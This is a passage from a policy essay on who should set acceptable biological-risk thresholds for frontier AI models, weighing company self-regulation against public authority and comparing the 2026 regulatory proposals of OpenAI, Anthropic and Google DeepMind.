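American legislators could narrow the gap with a smaller change. SB 53 gives a company 30 days after it changes its framework to publish the new version. A law could instead require 30 days' notice before a company weakens its framework, and let it strengthen its safeguards immediately. Company B could still lower its standard to 95%, but evaluators, customers and state officials would have a month to object before anyone could use the model. That wait would be longer than the two weeks needed to repair the filter.

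## Who should decide how much biological risk is acceptable

A company can answer most complaints about self-regulation by keeping its promises. One objection would remain even if every lab published a strict rule, followed it exactly and let auditors confirm it, because it concerns who has the right to choose the rule:

1. A capability threshold, together with its safeguards, helps to fix how much risk people outside the company must bear.
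2. Choosing a level of risk takes a judgement of value as well as fact.
3. The people who bear the risk did not choose the company's board and cannot remove it.
4. So the choice belongs to institutions that answer to those people.

Some lab leaders say that labs should not make such decisions alone. Sam Altman told G7 leaders in June 2026, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). OpenAI's *Our principles* also commits the company to ensuring that key decisions are "not just made by AI labs". The dispute is mostly about how much power labs would lose if others shared in these decisions.

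### Testing the premises

The first premise needs qualifying because an attacker's chances also depend on who sells DNA and on what other developers have released. A lab's choice therefore matters most when its model is ahead of everyone else's, as a new frontier model often is.

Strangers can also benefit from a release. A stricter threshold might delay a treatment for patients who, like the people put at risk, did not choose the company's board. Chesterman (2025) observes that debates about AI less commonly ask how its benefits and risks will be distributed. A company may reasonably believe that its model does more good than harm overall, even if the people at risk are not the ones who benefit.

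British safety regulation shows how value judgments shape risk thresholds. The Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the most a worker should normally face, but sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The tenfold difference reflects a view, which no measurement could supply, that people who know about a danger and are paid to face it have accepted more risk than people who merely live nearby.

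People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much biological risk is acceptable. Suppose releasing an AI model would save 300 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but carried a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an outbreak that killed 10 million people. The expected loss would be 100 lives a year, so the release would save 200 on balance. One person might approve it, while another might refuse to gamble with 10 million lives for a gain of that size. In practice, experts who forecast outbreaks disagree enormously about the probabilities, so somebody must also decide whether to favor release or caution when the risk is uncertain.

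The third premise is true, but it also applies to a delivery firm whose vans endanger pedestrians. Nobody expects a legislature to approve each of the firm's routes, though the law limits the vans' speed and makes the firm pay for injuries. An outbreak, however, could cause more deaths than any lab could pay compensation for. The premise therefore supports public control over severe risks that a company cannot compensate for, but not over most of a lab's decisions.

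When a national government decides how much biological risk is acceptable, its decision also affects people in other countries. Someone in Nairobi could die in the same outbreak as an American voter, but has no more say over the US Congress than over OpenAI's board. American regulation would make the decision more accountable to Americans but would do much less for everyone else.

### Two former directors of OpenAI

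Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley served on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote about the experience in The Economist six months later. *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* recalls that they joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about the company's approach to governing itself, but came to believe that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

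They accused Altman of undermining the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures. They wanted governments to take an active part but warned about rules that would protect the leading companies from competition.

Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, and Larry Summers, another new director, replied in the same magazine a few days later. They cited a review by an outside law firm, which had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or the pace of development. They also said Altman had been forthcoming with them and pointed to the board's new safety and security committee.

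The reply makes it harder to present the dismissal as a dispute about dangerous AI, but it does not address the broader problem that a board with full legal power to remove its chief executive could not enforce the decision once staff and investors resisted. A new committee of the same board could face the same resistance. However, this was one episode at one company, described by two of the people who lost the argument, and the staff may have had good reasons to want Altman back.

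Toner and McCauley's argument is about profit, so better incentives could in principle answer it. The public-authority objection would apply even to a lab with no investors. Toner came closer to that objection in her Senate testimony that September. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) described a gap between how people talk about AI inside and outside the leading companies. Voters can hardly hold anyone to account for a risk they have not heard about, even if insiders discuss it.

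### When a government chooses to rely on companies

Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that elected governments have already made the decision. Trump promised lighter regulation of AI before his election, and in his order of June 2026 he explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. Someone who believes in democratic authority cannot dismiss that choice just because it favours companies.

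A government can delegate a task without giving up the power to overrule whoever performs it. A city that pays a private firm to inspect its bridges can still decide to close one. In practice, it keeps this authority as long as it can see the firm's evidence, understand it and act against the firm's advice. If the city dismisses all its own engineers, it may still have the legal power to close a bridge but no way of knowing when a bridge should be closed.

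By this test, the United States has delegated some of the work on biological risk and given up much of its power to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies share their models by agreement, CAISI is small, and no federal law lets officials routinely block a dangerous release. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), the former regulators Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer ask, "Who is in charge of those in charge?" and call for an expert federal agency with enforceable rules. Brookings discloses funding from Google, Amazon and Meta, which are unlikely to have wanted this conclusion.

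It is also unclear how far the public has accepted self-regulation. Congress has failed to agree on an alternative, but it has not voted for self-regulation either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*, 73% of Americans said that labs were doing too little to prevent serious harm, although those respondents might not want a licensing agency.

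### Can governments do the job?

Another reply is that governments are too slow. Mustafa Suleyman, who has led AI companies and now runs Microsoft's AI business, argued in *The AI power paradox* that AI's complexity and speed would make it "almost impossible for governments to make relevant rules at a reasonable pace". Dario Amodei makes a similar complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay which compares Congress to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello.

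Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* dismisses the claim that AI is too complex to govern as, at best, "a shoddy defense of the broken incentive structure producing it". That is too harsh, since legislatures do take years to pass laws. But a legislature would only have to set the acceptable level of risk and could leave the tests to an agency.

Capacity also depends partly on money. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, estimates that a draft House bill would give CAISI about $100 million a year, and expects skilled staff to be harder to find than computing power. That is ten times what Congress allotted CAISI's predecessor in 2024, but CAISI would still have to compete with salaries at the labs.

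Companies are also partly to blame for lawmakers' lack of will. Pistor (2024) recounts how the technology industry, including Google, lobbied fiercely against a California bill on critical harms such as weapons of mass destruction. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. A company that helped defeat the bill is badly placed to argue that it must write its own rules because there is no law. This criticism does not apply equally to every lab, and Amodei points out that Anthropic supported the later laws in California, New York and Illinois.

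### A public decision can also be secret

The most worrying objection to state control, at least in 2026, is that it can be as unaccountable as control by a company. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) explains that under the June order, officials will classify the benchmark for advanced cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency will decide whether a model meets it. The order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives Congress's audit office no role. Hickok accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but it also prevents the public from judging the threshold.

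She also cites news that the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the request extends to biology, the public would lose one of the few sources of evidence outside the labs and their contractors.

Officials can also act arbitrarily. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had boasted online of kicking Anthropic out of his department "forever". There is no proof that this hostility influenced the decision about the models, but in such a case neither the company nor the officials can easily show that the company was treated fairly.

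These cases weaken the argument for giving officials unlimited discretion. They do not support leaving the decision to companies, because the people who bear the risk cannot see or challenge a company's private threshold any more than a government's secret one. Hickok compares the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish at least some of their criteria and courts can later examine the records. A biological regulator could keep its test questions secret and still publish its standard, its decisions and the main reasons for them.

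### When a company's rule becomes law

Early company rules can also help governments regulate. Legislators who start from existing rules can see which are vague and which companies have ignored them, so they are less likely to write a useless law. Labs invented the safety framework, and states now require labs to publish one. OpenAI calls the next step "reverse federalism", in which Congress builds a national standard on state laws. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a common baseline for that standard.

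The order in which Congress acts matters, however. OpenAI also wants a federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress does this before CAISI has working tests, the state rules will disappear before the federal system can replace them. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework released with Amodei's essay, is more cautious. It would let Congress override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

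### Capture and protection from rivals

Copying company rules into law can also lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because they can shape it to suit themselves. Capture can happen without bribery, because a regulator that depends on companies for its experts, data and methods may gradually adopt their view of the problem.

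All of these conditions exist in AI. Khan points out that a good evaluator has to hire people from the frontier labs because few people elsewhere have the expertise, and OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its methods together with developers. If the labs persuaded an agency to treat a model as dangerous only if it scored above 60% on a virology test, a model that scored 55% would be legal, however strict the statute sounded. Legislators would not have voted on that threshold. Khan suggests publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final text to the public body. She also recommends waiting periods for staff who move between labs and government.

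Others worry that the rules will be too strict for all but the largest companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked for a narrow exemption. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, made a similar complaint, though he has an obvious interest in making it.

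Fixed costs explain how this could happen. If testing cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on tests, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Ferguson had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" in August, so there is competition that could be lost.

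But a rule that helps large companies may still be necessary. Large drug companies cope better with clinical trials than small ones do, and few people would abolish the trials for that reason. The criticism also applies more to some proposals than to others. Anthropic's framework would cost the start-up in the example nothing, because it would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research.

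This exemption protects competition but weakens biosecurity somewhat, since a small company's model can help an attacker as much as a large company's. A government could avoid much of the conflict by testing every sufficiently capable model and paying for small developers' tests. Open-weight developers would still object if the results could block a release. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open models give developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools, and other large companies signed his letter supporting open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). That argument is weaker for biology, where defenders may need years to turn a model's help into a vaccine that people can get.

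### Three chief executives' plans

By mid-July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published proposals for regulation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that they agreed on outside testing and on American leadership, but not on whether the government should make the final decision. Altman's position appears in an article about an international forum and in a blueprint that OpenAI published for American law.

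| Plan | Who sets standards | Who tests models | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | That body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, models would have to pass to enter the US market |
| Altman's forum, July | Governments, independent experts and others, led by the US | Not specified | Not specified, though access to AI would depend on following the rules |
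| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI, in collaboration with developers | CAISI, with periodic checks by private assessors | Nobody outside the company |
| Amodei and Anthropic, June | Lawmakers set duties, and developers write their own frameworks | A government agency or approved private evaluators | The government, with limits still to be chosen |

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator. Labs would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests, including tests for biological threats. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them would become compulsory. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger were serious enough.

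Hassabis leaves open details that would determine how much authority his plan returns to the public. He wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board but does not explain who would appoint them or decide when the tests were ready to become compulsory, so the labs could remain in a voluntary scheme for years. If a federal agency could approve the body's rules and overturn its decisions, as the SEC can with FINRA, the public would eventually have real control. Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised the plan, according to Axios, perhaps because it is sensible or perhaps because it would require so little of them at first.

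Altman's forum would do the most for people outside the United States, if other governments had a real say in it. It would set standards and give AI to countries and companies that follow them. He cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), which identifies enforcement as the open question. The nuclear agency's inspectors can report a violation, but they cannot close a plant. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer, provided that governments and civil society take part and the results are binding.

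In the blueprint, OpenAI writes that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules". The blueprint would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory before release, but CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". A developer could read a warning about biological misuse, publish its response and release the model anyway. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. If CAISI had the staff for six evaluations a year and labs submitted ten models, they could release four without evaluation.

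Khan acknowledges a legitimate reason for this design, which is to avoid placing a single government censor between a company and its release. She thinks disclosure and later liability would be enough for most purposes, but not for a catastrophe, which neither can undo. The blueprint would give the public much better information but still let the company decide how much risk is acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with what Altman told the G7.

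Amodei goes furthest, asking for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block or reverse a release. Axios describes this as a power to act from the first day. Anthropic's framework is less definite, giving lawmakers a range of options and suggesting they could start with a lighter approach.

One of those options, meant to prevent abuse, would largely defeat the purpose by barring the agency from acting on "its own assessment of risk". The agency could step in only after a specific failure, such as a missing test, or after the developer or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Suppose a private evaluator put the chance of a deadly outbreak at 1 in 10,000 and did not consider that significant. Officials who found that risk intolerable could do nothing, so the evaluator would have made the value judgement for everyone.

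The events of June justify the worry about abuse, but Anthropic also lists a better protection, requiring the agency to seek a court order, with a fast procedure for emergencies. If the agency could use its own judgement but had to publish its reasons and persuade a judge, this plan would return more authority to the public than any of the others.

None of the three executives says how much biological risk would be acceptable. Anthropic refers to "significant" risk, Hassabis to benchmarks that his new body would choose, and OpenAI to "severe" risk, which Khan notes it never defines. American nuclear regulators answered a similar question in 1986 by deciding that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already faced. Nobody can yet test an AI model directly against such a number, but a legislature could debate one in public,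 and a lab or agency that proposed a threshold would then have to explain how the threshold met that goal.
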